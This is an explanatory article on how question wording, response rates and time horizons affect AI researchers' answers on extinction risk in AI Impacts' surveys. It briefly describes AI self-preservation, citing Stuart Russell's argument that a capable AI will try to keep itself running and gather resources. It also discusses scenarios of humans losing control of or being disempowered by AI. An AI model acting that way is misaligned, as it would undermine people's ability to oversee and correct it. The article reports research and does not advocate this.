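# How question wording and response rates affect AI researchers' survey answers on extinction risk

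## What were AI researchers asked about extinction, and what did they answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire in which machine learning researchers estimate how fast AI will advance and how it will affect humanity. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts and heads its research team (Pillay 2024, *TIME*), led all four rounds. Most of the questions are about when machines will be able to do particular tasks or jobs, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, writing a bestseller or working as a surgeon. A few are about catastrophe. For most wordings of these, the median (middle) answer is a 5% chance, and for one wording it is 10%.

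AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they have recently published, not by reputation, and writes to those whose email addresses it can find. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. (Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, not in journals.) According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts' results page for the second round, the team took a random half of the people who had published at either conference in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. It contacted about 4,271 of them between June and August 2022, and 738 (17%) replied.

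For the October 2023 survey, the team widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and offered $50 for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. The 2016 survey was much smaller. Its two main timing questions went to separate groups and drew 259 and 97 responses, so the whole sample was probably around 350.

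*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but it reports what researchers thought in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, a long time ago in this field. The 2023 results first came out as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version incorporated the 2022 results.

### The four wordings

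The broad outcome question is the oldest of the four questions that mention extinction, and the only one that AI Impacts has used since 2016. Respondents first read a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assume that HLMI will exist and estimate how good or bad it will be for humanity "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. These are "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' published questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), has a box for each outcome that starts at 0, with a total underneath. The number that people quote from this question is the percentage respondents give to "extremely bad".

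That last box is vague. Extinction is only an example of what belongs there, and a respondent could just as well have had a permanent worldwide dictatorship in mind. To find out what people meant, AI Impacts added two more direct questions in 2022 and a third in 2023:

- **The general extinction question.** Respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
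- **The loss-of-control question.** The outcome is the same, but the cause is now "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- **The hundred-year question**, new in 2023. This is the general extinction question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

Respondents answer each of these questions by typing a single percentage into an empty box. The questions don't mention HLMI, so someone who doubts that such machines will ever exist can give a lower percentage for that reason, which the broad outcome question does not allow.

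None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The three direct questions also cover a future in which humans survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them, so "a 5% chance of extinction" is fairly loose shorthand for the answers. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods, that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster.

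### Who got which question

Each ESPAI participant sees only a random selection of the questions. That is why AI Impacts could tell participants in 2022 to expect the survey to take about 15 minutes, although the full questionnaire fills 42 printed pages.

In the 2023 survey, everyone got the broad outcome question fairly early, and it was the only question they could not skip. In all, 2,704 people (97% of the sample) answered it. Everyone who reached the end of the survey was then randomly assigned one of the three direct questions. About half got the general extinction question, a quarter the loss-of-control question and a quarter the hundred-year question, and 2,637 people (95% of the sample) answered the one they got. Almost every respondent therefore answered two questions about something like extinction.

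Because AI Impacts assigned the three questions at random, the groups that answered them differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as the groups grow. If respondents had chosen their own question, people who worry about losing control of AI might have picked the loss-of-control question, and a higher number there would have reflected who chose it rather than how it was worded. If everyone had answered all three in a row, respondents would have noticed how similar the questions were, and many would have adjusted their answers to fit together.

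In 2022, AI Impacts gave people who had already taken the 2016 survey, or a related one from 2019, their old questions again instead of a newly drawn set, so that it could follow the same people over time. The direct extinction questions were new in 2022, so this probably matters more for the timing questions.

### The answers

The table shows the published results for each year and question wording. N is the number of people who answered. For the broad outcome question, the figures are the probabilities respondents assigned to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A dash means the survey reports cited here give no figure.

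| Year | Question | N | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Broad outcome | – | 9% | – | 5% | – |
| 2022 | Broad outcome | 559 | 14% | – | 5% | – |
| 2022 | General extinction | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1% | 5% | 19% |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2% | 10% | 29% |
| 2023 | Broad outcome | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% | – |
| 2023 | General extinction | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23% | 5% | 19% |
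| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 26% | 10% | 29% |
| 2023 | Hundred-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2% | 5% | 19.9% |

There is no row for 2024 because AI Impacts does not seem to have published that round's results as of early December 2026. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer surveys than the ones above, in a thread by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. She still described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ, which probably dates from late 2025, since it mentions the journal publication as recent.

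The columns show the median and mean answers. For the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5%, the middle answer when all 1,321 are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean was 16.2%, the sum of the answers divided by 1,321.

The mean answer, 16.2%, is far above the median of 5% because very high answers raise the mean but not the median. The median would still be 5% if everyone in the upper half had answered 90%. Half of the answers are 5% or lower, so that half contributes at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The upper half must contribute at least the other 13.7 points, which means its answers average at least about 27%.

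The interquartile range is the spread of the answers that remain after removing the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. Here it is 19 points. Since nobody can answer below 0% and the median is 5%, the bottom of that range must lie between 0% and 5%, and the top between 19% and 24%. A quarter of the respondents therefore put the risk at 19% or higher. By the same reasoning, the 29-point range on the loss-of-control question means that a quarter of that group answered 29% or higher.

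The standard deviation also measures spread, as a typical distance from the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). Here it is 23 points, which is larger than the mean. Since the answers cannot fall below zero, this is a sign of a lopsided distribution, with many low answers and a long tail of high ones.

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so 5% is a poor summary of their views. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of exactly 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was 38% on the broad outcome question, 41% on the hundred-year question, 47% on the general extinction question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. One respondent in ten gave at least 25% on the broad outcome question.

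Many respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extreme outcome opposite to the one they leaned toward. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group gave at least 5% to the "extremely bad" outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to the "extremely good" one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the average probabilities for all five outcomes, from best to worst, as 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. These add up to 100% because each person's five numbers do. The medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to only 75%. Each median is calculated separately, so the five together need not match any one person's forecast.

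The median answer to the broad outcome question was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. It is not obvious why the mean changed. The wider range of venues surveyed in 2023 is unlikely to explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. The mean on the general extinction question barely changed between 2022 and 2023 (15.7% and 16.2%), so the drop on the broad outcome question is hard to read as a general loss of worry.

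### Why only 149 and 162 people in 2022

In 2022, 738 people took the survey, and 311 of them answered a direct question about extinction. Of these, 149 answered the general question and 162 answered the one about loss of control. The rest, more than half of the sample, did not necessarily refuse to answer.

Some of the shortfall came from people who left the survey early. Of the 738 respondents, 536 finished, and the extinction questions came just before the final questions, which were about the respondents themselves. But 225 of those who finished did not answer a direct extinction question. AI Impacts put the direct questions to only "a subset of participants", and each person in the subset got one of the two.

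According to Grace and colleagues, more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. If 311 people answered a direct extinction question, at most about 345 saw one, and about 190 of the people who finished the survey were never shown one. Other questions in the same round also had small samples. For example, only 263 people answered the one on how much society should prioritize AI safety research.

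The FAQ responds to a similar complaint about the 2023 round, that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. Its response is sound, because a small group drawn at random from the respondents is still a fair sample of them. Its reassurance about people dropping out is weaker for 2022, because it relies on 2023 figures, when 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

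Means from smaller groups are less precise. This precision is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of N. For the general extinction question, the standard error is 22.1/√149, or about 1.8 points, in 2022, and 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points, in 2023. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors either way, chance could have moved the 2022 mean by about three and a half points and the 2023 mean by a little over one. These figures account for chance in who got which question, but not for the people who never replied to the invitation. The larger 2023 groups gave nearly the same means and the same medians on both questions, so the small size of the 2022 groups does not seem to have distorted the results much.

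### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about. The ESPAI team tests for these effects. In the timing part of the 2023 survey, for example, half of the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was to exist by certain dates, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. Both formats ask how the probability of HLMI changes over time, but the 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second.

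In the table, the answers to the general extinction question and the loss-of-control question look inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of several ways that advances in AI could cause human extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. But the group asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the group asked the general one. When this result first appeared, in 2022, AI Impacts pointed out that it could be noise, since different random groups had answered the two questions. This was plausible with groups of 149 and 162 people, but it became harder to believe in 2023, when groups of 1,321 and 661 people gave the same two medians.

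A lower answer to the hundred-year question would be logical, because less can go wrong in a century than in all of the future. Compared with the question that had no time limit, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%.

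## How much does the answer change with the wording of the risk?

The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general extinction question, even though the loss-of-control question is narrower. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the higher median "weirdly more" than the lower. She suggested that the difference might just come from different people answering the two questions, with a median close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

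She was right about the divide. Chance is a poor explanation for the rest.

### Is the difference just chance?

The means are the better test here because every answer affects them. In 2023 the loss-of-control group had a mean of 19.4% and the general group 16.2%, a gap of 3.2 points. The standard errors of those means are about 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.0² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 points. The gap is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

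The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but its standard error is about 2.7 points, so a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 12. Pooling the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1 points. A pooled gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 600.

The inconsistency is larger than this gap suggests. Consistent answers to the narrower question should be lower than answers to the broader one, by however much risk people see in other routes, such as someone deliberately using AI to build a weapon. If respondents thought that a quarter of the total risk came from those routes, the loss-of-control mean in 2023 should have been about 12%, which is about 7 points below the actual mean.

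The doubled median is much flimsier than the gap in means. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so a great many answers sit at exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median is at least 10% as soon as more than half of a group answers 10% or higher, and when slightly fewer than half do, it can fall straight to 5%. In 2023, 47% of the general group and 51% of the loss-of-control group were at or above that line. (Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" at one point, but that can't be right, since the second group's median would then be above 10%.)

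If four people in every hundred answer 10% instead of 5%, the median can therefore move from 5% to 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.2 points. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the share answering at least 10% in the loss-of-control group as 51.4%, or about 340 of 661 people. Had ten of those 340 typed 5 instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10%, and probably nobody would have noticed a puzzle. The four-point difference in shares has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it would not be convincing on its own.

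Most of the gap in means must therefore come from higher up the scale. The interquartile ranges fit this, at 19 points for the general question and 29 for loss of control in both years. If respondents gave round numbers, the middle half of answers most likely ran from 1% to 20% for the general question and from 1% to 30% for loss of control. If so, the loss-of-control wording raised answers mostly among people who were already fairly worried, with little effect on those who thought the risk was tiny.

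### Why would a narrower question get a higher answer?

When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it named one possible explanation other than noise for the difference in answers. This was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. The heuristic is the standard explanation for the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the fallacy in 1983. Their best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of their subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

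A less famous experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the extinction questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future with both events also includes a suspension. As in the ESPAI, no forecaster saw both versions, and the extra detail gave a reason for the outcome.

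Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, is more general. On this theory people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

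where s is the support. The important rule is that a general description has at most as much support as its parts have when someone lists them separately. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one by one, the averages added up to 73%. "Natural causes" covers all of these, but it doesn't make people think of them all.

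Applied to the ESPAI, the idea is that respondents asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction" have to think of a mechanism themselves, while the other question gives them one. The formal rule sets only an upper limit on the support for the general description, so that support can fall below the support for a single part, but the rule doesn't predict when this will happen.

The explanations make different predictions, although the existing data can only partly separate them:

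- If the gap were chance, it should have headed toward zero in the larger 2023 groups and could just as easily have reversed. It shrank a little but stayed well clear of zero.
- If representativeness is at work, the story matters. Loss of control is the plot of a great many films, so naming it should raise the answers, while naming a dull or unfamiliar route to the same outcome should do little.
- If support theory is right, naming a route should help most when people would not have thought of it. The gap should then be smaller among respondents who had already thought a lot about the subject.

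The second and third predictions need comparisons that the published summaries don't contain. AI Impacts has only ever named one cause, so nobody knows how researchers would answer a question about another, such as misuse by terrorists or a war between automated armies. The third prediction could be tested with the existing answers, because respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among those who had thought a lot about these impacts and 5% among those who had thought little, but that comparison covers extinction answers in general, not the gap between the two wordings.

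Some respondents may also have misread the question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar. Someone in a hurry could take the inability as given and estimate only how likely it is to cause extinction. Suppose this person thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 30% chance of extinction if so. The intended answer is 12%, but the hurried one is 30%. With these numbers, about one person in six making that mistake would account for the whole 3.2-point gap, without any of them committing a fallacy. AI Impacts does test questions by having people talk aloud as they answer, which is a good way to catch misreadings, but this one could easily slip through.

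None of this shows which of the two numbers is the better estimate. A prompt can make people overestimate the probability of a scenario by making it vivid, or it can correct their estimate by reminding them of a scenario they had forgotten. Picturing an invasion of Poland misled the forecasters, but it is usually sensible for a doctor to list the possible causes of a symptom before guessing.

### A bigger gap that the medians don't show

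In 2023 the broad outcome question and the general extinction question both had a median of 5%, but their means were 9% and 16.2%.

This gap is more than twice as large as the one between the general and loss-of-control questions, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Everyone who answered the general extinction question had already answered the broad one, in a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. Even if the broad answers were as widely spread as the extinction answers, the 7.2-point gap would be about nine standard errors. The mean across all three direct questions, including the one with a hundred-year limit, was about 16.6%, so the choice of direct question hardly matters.

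The broad outcome question also got the lower answer, though two differences should have made it higher. Its "extremely bad" category covers more than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents are told to assume HLMI will exist, which for most people should raise the estimated danger.

The broad outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, so it excludes the possibility that a weaker AI system wipes out humanity first. The general extinction question includes that possibility, but it would explain the gap between the answers only if respondents saw about 7 percentage points of risk from AI that falls short of HLMI, nearly as much as they gave to HLMI itself.

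The answer format probably matters more. When people divide 100% among several options, they tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen documented this effect, called partition dependence, in 2005, including among people with training in decision analysis.

The pull toward an even split raises answers to both questions, but it is stronger for the direct question. The broad question has five options, so an even split gives each 20%, and most respondents think that "extremely bad" deserves less than that. The direct question has two implied options, that the catastrophe happens or that it doesn't, so an even split gives each 50%.

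A uniform pull toward an even split could produce both observed means, but it can't explain the many low answers. Suppose that everyone's answer gave a weight of 24% to the even split and 76% to what they really believed, and that the average real belief was 5.5%. The five-option question would then produce a mean of 0.24 × 20 + 0.76 × 5.5, or about 9%, and the direct question would produce 0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 5.5, or about 16%. These match the observed means, but nobody could answer the direct question with less than 12%, and half of the respondents answered 5% or less. A minority of respondents could still be strongly pulled toward the even split, for instance people who type 50 when they mean that they have no idea.

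Support theory gives a similar result for a different reason. The direct question describes only the catastrophe. The broad outcome question also describes the alternatives, including "rapid growth in human flourishing", which gives them more support. To use made-up numbers, if the catastrophe has a support of 1 and a vague "everything else" has 5, the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/6, or about 17%. If describing the alternatives doubles their support to 10, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The same rule that could raise the loss-of-control answer could therefore also lower the broad one.

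The layout of the form may be a simpler explanation. In the broad outcome question, the five boxes start at 0 and "extremely bad" comes last, so a respondent whose first four answers add up to 100 can leave the fifth at 0. On the direct question, respondents have to type 0 themselves.

The small gap in 2022 is a problem for all of these explanations. The mean that year was 14% on the broad outcome question and 15.7% on the general extinction question. Because the latter got only 149 answers, the true gap could have been anywhere from about −2 to 6 points, just short of the 7.2 points of 2023. The five options were the same in both years, so if dividing 100% among them lowers the answer, it should have done so in 2022 as well.

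The top end of the broad answers changed. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of people giving at least 50% to the "extremely bad" outcome rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. That rise probably explains more than half of the increase in the mean between those years, but it did not change the median. By 2023, only about one in ten respondents gave the outcome at least 25%. Answers to the general extinction question did not also fall, though they should have if the most worried people had left the sample or become less worried.

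This makes question order a more likely explanation than the five boxes. AI Impacts notes that it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. One likely cause is a new set of questions about eleven worrying scenarios, such as misinformation and worsening inequality. About half of the respondents rated these scenarios, and AI Impacts points out that they did so before the survey had mentioned extinction. People who have just been thinking about deepfakes may have more ordinary bad outcomes in mind when they reach the five boxes. The points lost from "extremely bad" between 2022 and 2023 did move to the middle of the scale, but "neutral" and "on balance good" gained about 3 points each, while "on balance bad" gained only about 1.

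Question order could also have raised the later answer. Before the direct questions about extinction, 1,322 people answered a question about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable AI system will try to keep itself running and gather resources, and may produce results that nobody wanted. Another 1,329 answered a question about AI safety research, with "long-term existential risks" among its examples. The two groups add up to almost exactly the number of people who finished the survey, so nearly everyone seems to have read one question or the other before giving a probability of extinction. But the 2022 survey already included both topics, so they can't explain the change between the years unless their position changed.

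Both ideas are easy to check because respondents were assigned at random and AI Impacts has put the anonymized answers online. One check compares the broad answers of people who had rated the scenarios with those of people who hadn't. The other compares the extinction answers of the Russell group with those of the safety-research group. If neither shows a difference, the 2023 gap becomes harder to explain.

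The gap also bears on a common complaint about the direct questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to their framing, which asks people to estimate the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A question that mentions only a catastrophe does encourage people to take it seriously. The broad outcome question is the natural comparison because it gives good outcomes as much space as bad ones, and its mean is a little over half as high, which lends the complaint some support. But the 2022 means were close together, and the typical researcher still answered 5% on the more balanced question.

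### The survey that found 2%

One survey outside the ESPAI series got a median below 5% with a very similar question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of this survey, which ran mostly in the autumn of 2019. The team contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, 20% of whom responded, and recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. In all, 373 people divided 100% among the same five kinds of outcome, and the median for the worst one was 2%.

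The natural baseline for the 2019 survey is the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. The other medians hardly differ. "Extremely good" got 20% in both surveys, "on balance good" got 25% in 2016 and 27% in 2019, and "on balance bad" got 10% in both.

The most obvious reason is that the newly contacted researchers, who made up most of the sample, were asked about a less powerful machine. Instead of the ESPAI's HLMI, which can do every task, Zhang and colleagues asked them about "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines are less likely to take over the world, because they may still need people for up to a tenth of the work and only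 have to beat the median worker at the rest. To the extent that this explains the lower median, the difference comes from asking about a different technology rather than from framing.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the definition mattered. The people they recontacted from 2016 got the old definition, and a regression found no significant difference between their answers and those of the new group. This is limited evidence because the recontacted group had at most 84 people, so the test could detect only a large difference. The test also used a single score for each person's overall outlook, on a scale where "on balance good" counts as 1 and "neutral" as 0. If "on balance bad" counts as −1 and "extremely bad", the extinction box, counts as −2, moving 3 percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" changes the score by just 0.03, so the test could easily miss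 a real difference in the extinction box.

The round-number problem applies here as well. A median of 2% means that fewer than half of the respondents gave 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023. The difference between the surveys is real, but comparing medians of 2% and 5% makes it look large, when a shift of around ten respondents in a hundred could have produced it. Opinion may also have changed, since the survey with the 2% median came before GPT-3 and well before ChatGPT. However, that explanation would require concern to have fallen after 2016 and then recovered by 2022.

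AI Impacts warns against direct comparisons with much of the 2019 data, because Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions and the ESPAI had already shown how much framing can matter. The warning is reasonable, but if a modest change of definition can make two surveys incomparable, then the 5% figure also depends on its particular wording.

### Do all the versions agree?

In its FAQ, AI Impacts responds to doubts about wording by saying that its four questions got similar answers in 2023. It concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, however the question is worded.

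This holds within the ESPAI as a claim about a minimum. Even on the broad outcome question, which had the lowest mean, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. The claim also holds regardless of why the loss-of-control answers are higher, because the general extinction question reaches 5% without them.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that wording has little effect. When answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% over a wide range of opinion. It can be 5% when only 51% of people answer 5% or more, and also when 49% answer 10% or more. A few extreme answers barely affect the median, which is useful, but here quite large changes among ordinary answers can also leave it unchanged. Across the four questions in 2023, the share of people giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, and the mean from 9% to 19.4%. All four questions lead to the same conclusion about whether the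 typical researcher takes the risk seriously, but a cost-benefit analysis that multiplies the mean by the world's population would give results that differ by about a factor of two.

### What did respondents count as "similarly permanent and severe"?

AI Impacts guessed in March 2023 that much of the "extremely bad" answer referred to disasters on the level of human extinction, because the direct questions also got medians of 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues suggest in the journal version that this "might" be so. The argument is plausible but weakly supported. It relies on the two kinds of question getting similar answers, which is true of the medians but not of the 2023 means. Two questions can also get the same number from people who are thinking of different things.

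It also doesn't resolve the main ambiguity. "Disempowerment" could mean a world in which AI systems keep a few humans captive, or one in which people live comfortably but have no influence over their governments and economies. Whether the second is "similarly severe" depends on the researcher's values, so two researchers with identical forecasts could give very different percentages.

Grace used this wording because she is interested in futures that are effectively the end of humanity, and not all of these require everyone to die. But literal extinction may be only a small part of the figure, and AI Impacts counts this doubt among the survey's most serious limitations. In its FAQ, AI Impacts bases the doubt on respondents' written comments and an impression that AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. It adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind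 than "disempowerment" does. That matters for reducing the risk, since protection against an engineered pandemic would do nothing about a slow handover of decisions to machines.

Reanalyzing the existing answers can't separate the two outcomes, because respondents gave a single number for both together. Someone who answered 5% could have put the chance of literal extinction anywhere from zero to 5%.

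## Does the time horizon change the answer?

AI Impacts got a median answer of 5% to both its general extinction question, which has no time limit, and its hundred-year question, which covers the period up to 2123. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively.

The means differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of √(0.63² + 0.87²), or about 1.1 points. If the time limit had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in 11. The true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 4 points. The means therefore don't establish that the time limit had any effect, but they make a large effect unlikely.

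Other figures suggest that the time limit had some effect. When the question had no time limit, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 41% when it had one. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in only one or two surveys out of a hundred. The interquartile range was 19 points without the limit and 19.9 with it. Few people would answer 20.9%, so the middle half of answers probably ran from 1% to 20% without the limit and from 0.1% to 20% with it. The limit seems to have lowered the small and middling answers but not the high ones. This pattern needs to be confirmed in a second survey, though, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a striking one by chance.

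### Early risk or an ignored date?

The gap may be small because respondents think that nearly all of the risk falls within the next century, or because they took little notice of the words "within the next 100 years".

A worked example shows why equal answers need one of these explanations, or a mixture of them. Suppose the risk is the same every year and adds up to 5% over a century. The yearly risk r then satisfies

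1 − (1 − r)^100 = 0.05,

which makes r about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,950. Humanity gets through each century with a probability of 0.95, so the risk over 500 years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Over 1,000 years it is 40%, and with no time limit it approaches 100%. Someone who believed in a steady risk could not give 5% to both questions.

The yearly risk therefore has to fall fairly quickly. If one person had given both mean answers, 14.4% for the century and 16.2% for all time, and the yearly risk shrank at a constant rate, it would halve about every 33 years.

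This view is reasonable. Many arguments about AI risk concern a transition in which people either lose control when machines first outperform them or come through safely and face much less danger afterward. If that transition happens this century, most of the risk also falls in this century.

The respondents' own timing forecasts allow a rough check. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the combined forecasts from the 2023 answers. They give an 80% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2110, but only a 50% chance for every occupation. If advanced AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives and any catastrophe follows quickly, the mean answer to the hundred-year question should be a little over 80% of the mean answer to the general question, or about 13%, based on the task forecast. It should be only about 8 or 9% based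 on the occupation forecast.

The actual mean of 14.4% is far too high to fit the occupations forecast. It lies between the 13% that fits the tasks forecast and the 16.2% that would result if everyone ignored the date, and the sample is too small to rule out either.

Ignoring the date would be a case of scope insensitivity, which means giving much the same answer regardless of the size of what is being asked about. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

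People can also give nearly the same probability for different time horizons. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on whether the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall from power. Ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% within three months and 41% within six. People with outstanding forecasting records said 15% and 24%. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, but few of them have practice at forecasting politics or catastrophes, so many of them may well answer like the ordinary forecasters.

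AI Impacts uses the hundred-year question as a robustness check and correctly points out that a 5% risk within a century implies at least a 5% risk overall. But the check is weak, because a careful respondent who expects the danger early and a careless one who overlooks the time limit would each give the same answer with or without the limit. Matching answers also can't support a claim about this century unless respondents had this century in mind.

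Asking about a shorter period would separate the two explanations. If a random group got the question with "within the next 10 years", people who ignored the date would still say 5%, while people who were thinking about dates should give much lower numbers, because the combined forecast for HLMI did not reach 50% until 24 years after the survey. A longer period, such as 500 years, would not separate the explanations, since both predict about the same answer as for 100 years.

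The existing answers allow a cruder test, because most respondents also forecast when HLMI would arrive. Among those who expected it within about 20 years, the general and hundred-year answers should be nearly equal under either explanation. Among those who expected it to take more than a century, the hundred-year answers should be much lower than the general ones, unless respondents ignored the hundred-year limit. Only about 400 people answered both the hundred-year question and the HLMI question, so this test could detect a big difference but probably not a small one.

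### The same forecast in two formats

The survey's timing questions show much larger framing effects. For each one, respondents gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Half gave the probability for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

The 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away when the question used fixed years (837 people) and 17 years away when it used fixed probabilities (875 people). Both formats would produce the same curve if people had a settled forecast in mind. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the overall forecast moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during a year of startling AI progress.

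Adamczewski also published the raw answers, before any processing. The table shows the medians.

| What respondents estimated | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

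In the tasks column, the typical respondent who was given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance at 20 years. The typical respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years, and reached 50% at 40 years.

Question format also affects forecasts of more ordinary milestones. When the question fixed the year at 2043 and asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by then, the median answer was 50%. When it fixed the probability at 50% and asked for the year, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

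These answers at least show that researchers can respond to a time horizon. The fixed-years group's median rose from 10% to 30% to 50% as the period grew. But this group saw all three periods together, which makes the differences hard to miss, whereas each person who got the hundred-year question saw only one period.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest timing gap comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047. A separate group of 774 people forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116.

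The two forecasts seem to contradict each other, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the gap between the two dates has been more than 60 years in every published round, and in 2022 it was 104 years (2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs).

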